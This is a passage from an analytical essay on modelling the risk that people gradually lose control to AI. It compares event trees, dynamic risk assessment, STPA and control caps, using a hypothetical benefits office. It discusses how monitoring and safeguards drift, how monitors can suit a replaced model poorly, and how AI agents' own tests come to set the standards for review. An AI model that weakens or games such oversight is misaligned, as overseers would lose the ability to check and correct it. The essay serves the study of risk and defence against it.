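| All four | 6% | 33% |

An event tree can give the right answer here if the analyst conditions each branch's probability on everything before it. The first order has a 0.50 probability of being signed, but once the director has signed the earlier orders, the probabilities for the next three are 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90. The product of all four is 0.33. An analyst who asked experts about each order separately would get 0.50 for all four and report 0.06.

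The mistake grows with the number of steps. With ten orders instead of four, the calculation gives 0.1% if it assumes independence and 17% if it includes the shared pressure. This is a serious problem for analyzing gradual disempowerment, which is supposed to happen through many small transfers of authority, and competition may be driving most of them.

Shared pressure also makes the director's first signature evidence that she will sign later orders. If her decisions are independent, the chance that she signs the remaining three orders after the first is 12.5%. If they all depend on the same pressure, her first signature raises the probability that the pressure is high from 50% to 90%, and the chance that she signs the other three is 66%. Acts can therefore be good predictors partly because they are evidence of a condition that the analyst can't observe directly.

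The analyst could instead add the pressure to the tree as a separate fork before the four orders, just as a reactor's tree could have a fork for whether the shared power supply works. Funding pressure is harder to represent this way because it comes in degrees and may change during the five years. It might also not result from any one decision. If the ministry adopted its funding rule on a particular date, defenders of the decision view could call that the important decision event. But if the pressure came from falling costs at other offices, no single act created it.

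Jackson and colleagues point out that some models of cyber risk treat variables as independent, or nearly so, and miss how they depend on one another. They discuss Bayesian networks as an alternative. In these diagrams, arrows show which variables depend on which, and each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A network for the benefits office would need nine probabilities, one for the pressure and two for each of the four orders.

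The analyst needs so few numbers only if she is right that the pressure explains all of the connection between the orders. If each order could also depend on all the earlier ones in its own way, she would need 15 numbers for four orders and 1,023 for ten, without a separate variable for pressure. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the method's main limitations.

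### One office or any office

A tree can also go wrong because its entries don't specify whose decision they describe. Suppose an office has a 0.2 probability of letting AI refuse claims without a signature this year, and ten offices face the same choice independently. The chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

An analyst should use a probability of 0.2 for "this office lets AI refuse claims" and 0.89 for "at least one office lets AI refuse claims". The difference matters whenever someone turned down in one place can try another. Doctronic, for example, was talking to officials in three other states while setting up its pilot in Utah.

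Which probability is useful depends on what happens after the first office hands over its refusals. If that office's results persuade the ministry to recommend the practice everywhere, 0.89 is the useful figure. If people lose control only when most offices have handed over their refusals, 0.89 is misleading, because on average only two of the ten will have done so.

Shared pressure has the opposite effect here. If each office's probability is 0.35 in a year of high pressure and 0.05 in a year of low pressure, the average is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one office acts falls from 0.89 to 0.69. An analyst who ignores a shared cause will therefore underestimate the chance that every step happens and overestimate the chance that at least one does.

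### How finely to divide a step

Suppose the director has a 0.5 probability of raising the batch size from twenty cases to fifty. The analyst could enter this as one order, or as ten orders that each add three cases. If she chooses ten and judges each to be 0.9 likely, which sounds generous, the result is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

The probability has dropped from 0.50 to 0.35, though nothing about the office has changed. This is known as the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages that must all happen, gives each a fairly high probability, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes that the outcome is unlikely.

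One cause is that people hesitate to give any stage a probability as high as 0.98. Another is that they forget how much more likely each stage becomes once the earlier ones have happened. A director who has already added three cases nine times will almost certainly do it again. If the first order has a probability of 0.6 and each of the other nine has 0.98, the product is 0.50, as it should be.

Critics of the label reply that multiplying is correct. If each of the ten stages really has a probability of 0.9, given the stages before it, then 0.35 is right and the original 0.5 was too high. People often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make the story less likely, and dividing it into stages is a good way to notice this. The critics also object that calling a low estimate a fallacy doesn't show which stage's probability is wrong.

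They are right that an objector should be able to name the stage, but that doesn't make the finely divided estimate reliable. Ten stages with a probability of 0.90 each give 0.35, while ten at 0.95 give 0.60, and few experts could say whether 0.90 or 0.95 fits a particular order. The analyst should therefore also estimate the whole step directly, ideally by counting how many comparable offices went from twenty to fifty. If the two estimates differ, she can look for the stage responsible.

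### What published models count as an event

Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control has only one event, the displacement of human labour, so it doesn't divide the process too finely. In Chin's example, widespread use of capable AI pushes people out of viable jobs until they can't afford to live. The pathway leaves out everyone who decides to adopt AI, any loss of influence over the state or culture that doesn't happen through employment, and relative disempowerment.

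Chin recognises that gradual loss of control doesn't come from a single defining event, and classes it as a non-linear risk. Chin recommends traditional risk management techniques for risks that follow a linear path, and a different kind of method, such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for non-linear ones. By this classification, an ordinary chain of events is the wrong tool for analysing gradual loss of control.

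The chain that Sienicki and Sienicki describe has more links, but only the first, the transfer of authority, looks like something a person could decide on a particular day. The erosion of people's influence is a process, and the disappearance of realistic ways back is a change in what people can still do. They represent human influence as a quantity between 0 and 1 that changes over time, but they give no scale for measuring it. Their model combines a chain of events with a continuous condition, and has no numbers for either.

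Their most useful contribution for an assessor is a rule for adding up the total. They separate permanent losses that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't:

total risk = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given the catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Gradual disempowerment can belong to the last term, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against dropping that term without explicitly assuming it is zero. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe, a one in ten chance that a catastrophe leads to permanent loss, and a 3% chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe. The total probability of permanent loss is then 3.2%, but an assessor who studied only catastrophes would report 0.2%.

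Such an omission could easily happen, because much current work on AI risk modelling concerns sudden harm. Jackson and colleagues focus on catastrophic misuse, where the events are things like the stages of a cyberattack. An event tree suits this problem well because an attacker has to get through one stage before trying the next, and each attempt succeeds or fails. They include only parts of loss of control and exclude labour displacement, though they think some of their questions about method may apply there too.

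### Scoring one AI system at a time

Wisakanto and colleagues offer the most detailed method of the four. An assessor traces a pathway from a feature of an AI system, such as its ability to plan, through intermediate steps to a harm. Each step is a discrete change. It can be a change in the state of a system, the deployment of a capability or the crossing of a critical threshold, and it doesn't have to be anybody's decision. An assessor could therefore include "fewer than ten officials can decide a difficult case unaided" as a step, which a list of the director's orders would leave out.

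Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and to consider how many opportunities it has to happen. An assessor who followed these instructions would avoid both the 6% estimate for the benefits office and the confusion between one office and ten. The assessor would still need a source for the numbers, and for steps that pass through society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect most estimates to come from structured expert judgement.

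They ask for likelihoods in broad bands, each usually covering a factor of ten. The top band runs from 1 in 10 up to certainty, and the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The assessor combines the band with one of six levels of severity to get a risk level from 0 to 9. The mistakes described above affect the bands differently:

| Mistake | Correct estimate | Mistaken estimate | Effect on the band |
|---|---|---|---|
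| Dividing one step into ten | 0.50 | 0.35 | None |
| Ignoring shared pressure, four orders | 0.33 | 0.06 | One band too low |
| Ignoring shared pressure, ten orders | 0.17 | 0.001 | Three bands too low |

Broad bands therefore hide errors caused by dividing a step too finely, at least in this case, but they do little to limit errors when many steps share a cause. For a harm of the second-highest severity, the mistake in the bottom row would lower the risk level from 9 to 6.

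When an assessor finds several scenarios in the same part of the analysis, the report shows the highest risk level among them. Wisakanto and colleagues do this because averaging would let minor scenarios dilute a serious one. But the highest level can understate the total risk. If an AI system could cause the same harm in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one is about 40%, which belongs in a higher band than any of the ten. Nuclear analysts avoid this by adding the frequencies of all the paths to core damage.

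Each assessment covers one AI system, or at most a family of related versions, over a fixed period. Wisakanto and colleagues give one year and five years as examples. Suppose 200 agencies each use a different AI system, and each system takes over 0.5% of the state's decisions during ten years. Each of the 200 assessments could correctly report a small effect, but nobody would have assessed the combined result. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, and say it is especially important for future research to find ways of modelling correlated failures across several AI systems.

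The method can represent slow damage. Wisakanto and colleagues list "propagation operators", which describe how a harm spreads or grows between steps. One is accumulation, in which small harms add up to a major one. Another is entrainment, in which some people's use of a system pressures others to use it, much as competition does in the replacement argument. In their medical example, biased diagnoses build up, spread as other providers adopt similar models, and become harder to escape as medical practices adapt to relying on them.

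These operators are optional, however, and the version of the assessment that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for standard use omits them. An assessor could follow that recommendation without having to ask whether small transfers of authority were accumulating.

The severity scale is also better suited to visible damage. Its top level includes 500 million deaths, most people being unable to earn enough to live, and AI capturing nearly all the value in the economy. The last might apply to relative disempowerment. But the scale has no direct measure of influence, so an assessor would struggle to score a prosperous country whose elections no longer affected what its government did. It is also unclear how well the method works in practice, because it was still in early user testing in 2025 and its creators had not yet published full case studies.

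### A register of authority changes

If gradual disempowerment does consist of decisions, an assessor needs a record of them while people can still reverse them. This could be a register of authority changes, in which every entry has an owner, a date and a review. For their own assessments, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that each organisation name a person responsible for starting the next assessment and decide in advance what should prompt it, such as a major update to the AI model. A register would apply similar rules to each transfer of authority.

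The benefits office's register might look like this:

| Change | Owner | Date | Next review | Review sooner if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials sign drafts in batches | Head of claims | March, year 2 | March, year 3 | Officials catch fewer than 80% of planted errors |
| AI pays small claims unsigned | Head of finance | June, year 3 | June, year 4 | The average payment rises by 10% |
| AI refuses claims unsigned | Head of claims | May, year 4 | May, year 5 | Officials overturn more than 5% of refusals on appeal |
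| AI reviews appeals first | Head of appeals | January, year 6 | January, year 7 | Fewer than ten officials can decide a difficult case unaided |

The owner should have the power to undo the change, since otherwise the review can produce only a recommendation. The register should also record decisions to change nothing, such as Utah's refusal to halt the Doctronic pilot.

A register kept this way would help with all three errors in the event tree. If each entry gives the reason for the change, and three of the four orders were made because of the ministry's funding rule, the analyst will know not to treat the orders as independent. If the office combines small changes of the same kind into one entry, ten orders that each add three cases to a batch will count as one change from twenty to fifty. And if sixty offices keep registers and twelve of them let AI refuse claims within a year, the analyst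 has some basis for using 0.2 for one office.

If a government had 3,000 entries and each took two hours a year to review, it would need about four full-time officials for the reviews. If it handed the reviews to AI to save those salaries, that would also be a transfer of authority and would need its own entry.

The fall from thirty experienced staff to six would have no entry, because nobody ordered it. Only the condition in the last row would require the owners to act on it, and that condition applies from year 6. By then most of the experienced staff might already have left.

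## Can models with a continuously changing state do better?

An engineer would deal with the register's missing entry by adding a state variable, a quantity that describes a system's condition at a given moment. For a reactor, it might be the coolant temperature, and for the benefits office, the number of officials who can decide a difficult case without help. A state variable can change without anyone ordering the change. Dynamic PRA is risk assessment in which the probabilities of events depend on time and on state variables.

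Engineers developed most of its methods in the late 1980s and early 1990s. An ordinary event tree might record that a pump failed and then a valve, but Parhizkar explains in *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) that the outcome also depends on when they failed and how hot the reactor was.

### Motion and jumps

*Optimization of piecewise-deterministic Markov models* (1984), by the mathematician Mark Davis, describes the general form of these models, which combine smooth, predictable motion with sudden jumps. Some jumps happen at random, and others whenever the process reaches a boundary. "Markov" means that the future depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there.

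Suppose *x* is the number of experienced officials in the benefits office, and *i* is the set of orders the director has signed so far. Between events, *x* follows a fixed rule that depends on *i*:

dx/dt = f_i(x)

Events happen at a rate λ that depends on the current state:

chance of an event in the next short interval Δt ≈ λ_i(x) × Δt

When an event happens, *i* changes, and *x* follows a different rule from then on. An event can also change *x* immediately, as when a director dismisses ten people in one day.

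For example, the office might lose 10% of its experienced staff a year while officials decide the difficult cases, and 20% a year once AI decides them. Of 30 experienced officials, 22 would remain after three years at the first rate and 15 at the second. As staff leave, a backlog grows, and the director becomes more likely to sign the next order. The model can therefore include both her decisions and the departures nobody ordered, and each can affect the other.

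Devooght and Smidts (1992) applied this mathematics to reactors. Their method is equivalent to an event tree that can branch at any instant, which engineers call a continuous event tree. It also gives the probability that the system leaves a safe range and the average time it takes to do so.

This is useful for relative disempowerment, which might never produce an accident. Suppose an assessor again measures human control *H* from 0 to 1 and considers anything above 0.6 safe. If control starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate, equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.08 a year, it leaves the safe range after about 13 years at the slower rate or 5 at the faster one. The average is about 9 years, and the chance of leaving within ten years is 50%. The assessor can calculate both figures without naming any event that would take control below 0.6.

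### A worked case

Falling control can also make accidents more likely. Suppose serious accidents happen at a yearly rate of

0.001 × exp(6(1 − H))

These numbers are invented. They give one accident in 1,000 years at full control and about one in 50 years when *H* is 0.5. To get the chance of at least one accident, the assessor adds up the rate over the whole period and uses a standard formula, which Brissaud, Smidts and colleagues (2010) include in *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Cooperating Digital-Based Systems*:

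chance of an accident = 1 − exp(−∫ rate dt)

| Control over ten years | Rate added up | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| Stays at 0.75 | 0.045 | 4.4% |
| Slides evenly from 1 to 0.5 | 0.064 | 6.2% |
| Drops from 1 to 0.5 in one act after five years | 0.105 | 10.0% |

An analyst whose event tree contained only acts would have no entry for the slide. If she kept using the accident rate for full control, she would report a risk of 1.0% instead of the correct 6.2%. About four-fifths of the risk in the slide comes from its last five years, so ten years without an accident would be weak evidence that the next ten will be safe.

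Control averages 0.75 over the decade in each of the last three rows, yet the risk ranges from 4.4% to 10.0%, so an assessor can't work out the risk from average control either. She needs to know how long control stayed at each level.

Timing matters for the sudden drop too. The risk is 15.0% if the drop comes after two years and 4.7% if it comes after eight. An event tree with the entry "control drops to 0.5 within ten years" would put both cases on the same path. Devooght and Smidts (1996) similarly use the crossing of a safety threshold to show why timing matters when several sequences of events are under way at once.

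The single act looks worse than the slide here only because it leaves control at 0.5 for five years. If control slid to 0.5 over the first five years and stayed there, the risk would be 12.4%, higher than for the single act.

Events can also restore control. Suppose that in the sixth year of the slide, when *H* has reached 0.7, a scandal leads the legislature to raise it to 0.9, and the slide then resumes. The ten-year risk falls from 6.2% to 3.0%. If scandals become more likely as control falls, the model has the kind of stabilising feedback that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios.

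### How engineers calculate the risk

Few real systems have equations this simple, so engineers usually use simulations. The analyst chooses the order of events in an ordinary event tree, but in a dynamic event tree, a program linked to a simulation of the system generates that order, as Hejase, Kurt and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Backtracking Process Algorithm*.

For the benefits office, the program might advance one month at a time and split the simulation whenever the director could sign an order. One copy would continue with the order and the other without it, each with its own staffing and backlog. According to Parhizkar, dynamic event trees are the most commonly used method because they fit easily into existing risk assessments. Some programs also simulate the people in a reactor's control room, dividing them into those who decide, those who act and those who advise.

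Another method is cell-to-cell mapping, in which the analyst divides each state variable into intervals, called cells, and samples many starting points in every cell. She runs each point forward by one time step and counts how many land in each cell. If half the points that start in one cell end up in the next one down, the probability of that move is 0.5. She combines these probabilities with the chances of each event in a table, then applies the table repeatedly to see where the system is likely to go.

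The cells can introduce errors. Suppose control falls by exactly 0.05 a year and each cell is 0.1 wide. Half the sampled points move down one cell each year, so the method assigns a 50% chance of falling one cell every year. After ten years it gives about a 5% chance that control has fallen by two cells or fewer, although it has fallen by five. Narrower cells reduce the error but require more calculation.

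The method also ignores history unless the analyst adds variables to represent it. Two offices might each have ten experienced officials, with one training more and the other losing its last ones. Unless she also records the number of trainees, she will predict the same future for both.

### When an ordinary event tree is enough

Izquierdo, Melendez and Devooght (1996) proved that classical event trees follow rigorously from this theory only when events happen at setpoints. A setpoint is a condition that depends only on the current values of the state variables. For example, if emergency cooling starts automatically at a certain temperature, the analyst knows what the temperature was when the cooling started.

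Institutions mostly lack setpoints. A director might order unsigned refusals when her backlog reaches 2,000 claims, when it reaches 5,000, or never. But lawmakers can create a setpoint, as in the earlier example, by requiring a vote when measured control falls below 0.50. An assessor can put that vote in an event tree and know how much control was left at the time. An assessor therefore loses less by using an ordinary event tree when institutions tie their decisions more closely to measurements.

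### What the extra detail costs

If one measure of control is divided into ten cells, and the director may or may not have signed each of four orders, there are 160 possible states. The table of moves between them has up to 25,600 entries. With separate measures for the economy, the state and culture, and ten possible decisions, there are about a million states and up to about a trillion entries.

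Hejase and colleagues reduce the calculation by working backwards from the accident and dropping any path whose probability falls below a cut-off. Using a cut-off is risky when studying gradual disempowerment. In the earlier example of an economy that AI could take over in 120 different orders, each order has a 0.5% chance. A program with a 1% cut-off would drop all of them and calculate the risk as zero, although the true risk is 60%. Parhizkar reports that cut-offs make one of the older dynamic methods underestimate the probability of failure.

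A harder problem is that nobody knows the rates. The 6 in the worked case controls how quickly accidents become more likely as control falls, and changing it makes a large difference:

| Number used in place of 6 | Slide from 1 to 0.5 | Drop to 0.5 after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 17.9% | 36.6% |

Researchers could estimate the number for benefits offices. If they observed 100 offices with *H* at 0.5 for a year, they should see about 0.4, 2 or 9 accidents, depending on which row is right. They can't do this for a whole civilisation, because there is only one.

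Engineers have had trouble finding good data even for machines. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2007) showed how to connect dynamic models of a digital control system to an existing plant's risk assessment. The researchers expected that better software and more computing power could solve most of the difficulties, but they found it hardest to get failure data that people would accept. They thought that even without reliable numbers, the models could help identify important sequences of events. Brissaud and colleagues noted in 2010 that industry still made limited use of dynamic methods, partly because the theory was complex.

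The assessor also has to measure *H*. If one expert puts it at 0.5 and another at 0.7, the accident rates calculated from their estimates differ by a factor of more than three. So although a dynamic model is better than an event tree at representing how control erodes, its output may be no more accurate.

### Measuring human control

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Besides those mentioned earlier, such as AI's share of GDP and the complexity of legislation, they suggest several that might come closer to measuring influence. Each has a weakness:

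| Proposed indicator | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI spending that nobody supervises | A payment would count as supervised if somebody approved it without reading it |
| How common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | Closeness does not show how far the AI affects what people do |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces | An AI that drafts a policy does not necessarily decide it |
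| How far elections and similar mechanisms influence outcomes | Experts already disagree about how to measure this |

They also ask how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and most of these indicators can't distinguish the two. Suppose two doctors use AI for every diagnosis, but only one overrules it whenever it is wrong. The share of diagnoses involving AI is 100% for both, but only the doctor who overrules it has kept her real authority.

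The measurements companies have published since 2025 are similarly limited. Anthropic's index of AI research shows who does the work, and its data on Claude Code show how often users let the agent act without asking for approval. Both cover only one company's products or staff, and neither shows how often a person could still have changed the result. Planting errors to see whether people catch them measures that more directly, but only for one task in one office.

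Brissaud and colleagues keep the physical state of a reactor separate from the data about it, because a temperature sensor can get stuck on its last reading while the reactor heats up. An assessor should likewise keep indicators of human control separate from the control itself. In the office whose caseload quadrupled, the share of decisions that officials read fell from 86% to 21%, but the signature rate didn't reveal this because they still signed every decision.

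Averaging the indicators can also hide a danger, as in the earlier example of taxes and policing. If either is enough to give citizens leverage, a country that scores 1 on taxes and 0 on policing is safer than one that scores 0.5 on both, even though both countries average 0.5. An assessor has to know how the sectors interact before choosing a formula, so it may be better to report the indicators separately.

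### Drift towards an accident

Some safety researchers model gradual decline without probabilities or an initiating event. Jens Rasmussen's migration model, from the 1990s, has three boundaries, beyond which an organisation goes bankrupt, gives its staff more work than they can bear, or has accidents. Managers try to save money and staff try to save effort, so the organisation moves away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

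The ministry rewards the benefits office for closing claims, and officials want to go home on time. Signing drafts faster helps with both. Everyone can see the budget and the length of the working day, but nobody can easily see how much worse the reviews have become. The office can cross the safety boundary without consequence until an unusual batch of errors arrives.

Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible to the people near it and teaching them how to cope there. Planted errors could make it visible, because officials would learn how many they had missed. The worked case assumed that control falls steadily without anyone wanting it to, and Rasmussen's model explains why that might happen. The model doesn't predict how quickly control would fall or how near the boundary is.

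### What STPA finds

Chin suggests STPA, a method from MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, for risks that don't follow a linear path. STPA treats safety as keeping a system within limits, so an analyst looks for ways that control could become inadequate even if every component works as designed.

The analyst starts by listing the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. She then draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information they get back. For each action a controller can take, she asks what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed, too long, or too short. Finally, she looks for reasons each of these might occur.

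One action in the benefits office is to stop the AI when it refuses valid claims, but this would come too late if appeals go to the AI first and officials take months to learn of the errors. The analyst can find this weakness without assigning it a date or probability.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to list ways that people could lose control of AI. In one, the people in charge recognise that they should shut a system down but depend on it too much to do so. In another, they relax safeguards after a period without accidents, mistaking luck for safety. Both are close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Barrett and colleagues tried their list only on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to search chats for bomb threats.

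They also pass on Leveson's advice that, after an accident, organisations should fix what allowed their controls to deteriorate over time, instead of concentrating on the event that triggered the accident. Regular audits and a review of every significant change can catch problems earlier.

However, Barrett and colleagues analyse only a simple arrangement in which people directly control a system that contains AI. They leave out interactions between separate systems, people who use AI to help them control a system, and systems with no single controller. Gradual disempowerment involves all three, and it is hard to draw a useful diagram of control for an economy with nobody in charge.

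In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a generic AI company whose staff use AI agents to write code. They rejected event trees partly because gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger. Instead, they used STPA and two related methods, one to find gaps in published safety policies and the other to find how ordinary variation in people's work could combine to cause harm.

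Published policies describe access limits and monitoring in some detail but often don't identify who keeps the rules up to date. Reviewers check individual code changes, but nobody is clearly responsible for checking their combined effect. The policies also name who can expand a model's use but not who can reduce it. Companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally without publishing them.

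The most relevant finding is what Carlucci and colleagues call correlated control drift. Over several months, staff add exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and leave review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each choice is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken control.

Suppose, for example, that a company has four independent safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous changes. One dangerous change in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard gradually comes to miss 30%, 81 in 10,000 get through, so tripling each safeguard's miss rate makes the combined miss rate 81 times higher. A manager who approved one small adjustment at a time would probably not notice the increase.

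Other findings involve both sudden and gradual change. When a company replaces its AI model, its monitors may suddenly be unsuited to the new one. The agents' code and tests also accumulate gradually, until staff are judging new work by standards that earlier agents helped to set. A dynamic model would treat the replacement as a jump in the state and the accumulation as continuous change.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and haven't confirmed that any of this happens at a real company. They also didn't rank the dangers, because they lacked the data to estimate how likely or severe each was. An assessor could use their results to decide what to monitor, but not to calculate how much risk a safeguard would remove.

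### Setting limits and capping the total

If losses of control accumulate, an assessor needs a limit for each indicator and somebody who must act when an indicator reaches its limit. For AI companies, Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the amount of AI-written code compared with reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, the delay between an alert and a response, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help attackers.

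A limit has to allow for delays. Suppose control falls by 0.05 a year, the assessor measures it once a year, and hiring and training new officials takes two years. To keep control from falling below 0.5, she has to set the limit at 0.65, because three years could pass before the new officials are ready, and control would fall by another 0.15 in that time.

Approving each transfer separately can fail even if every approval is careful. Suppose a ministry lets an office's director hand decisions to AI whenever an order covers less than 15% of the office's work. Four orders of 12% each would pass, and AI would then decide 48% of cases. If the ministry instead capped the total at 40%, she could sign three of the orders, but to sign the fourth she would have to return some decisions to officials or ask for a higher cap.

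A cap also limits how far small risks add up. Shu and Wei point out that even a low error rate per action can produce a high overall risk over many actions. If each action has a one in a million chance of causing irreversible harm, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one such harm is about 10% after 100,000 actions and 63% after a million.

Besides keeping irreversible decisions with people, they would deny AI direct control of critical resources such as weapons, energy systems and large computing clusters. They would also limit how quickly an AI can expand its own authority without outside approval. They claim to prove that these rules keep people in control, but limiting how quickly an AI gains authority doesn't limit how much it eventually gains. An AI allowed to gain two percentage points of authority a year could gain 40 points in twenty years.

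In the worked case, a cap helps more as time passes. A cap that stops control from falling below 0.7 reduces the risk over the first ten years from 6.2% to 4.0%. Without the cap, control would continue falling to zero over the next ten years. If there had been no accident in the first decade, the risk in the second would be 72% without the cap and 5.9% with it.

Deciding what counts towards the cap is difficult. If the ministry counts only decisions without a signature, the director can stay under the cap by having officials sign files they haven't read. A better cap would count every decision that no official has properly reviewed, and the ministry would have to check the reviews by planting errors in a sample of files. It might also need to set a minimum number of experienced staff, since capping the AI's work doesn't stop people from resigning.

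Competition makes a cap hard to keep. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. The cap would also have to cover every office, since claims could otherwise move to one without a cap. The ministry could still raise the cap whenever costs became uncomfortable, but an official would then have to sign an order stating how much of the whole system's work AI may do.
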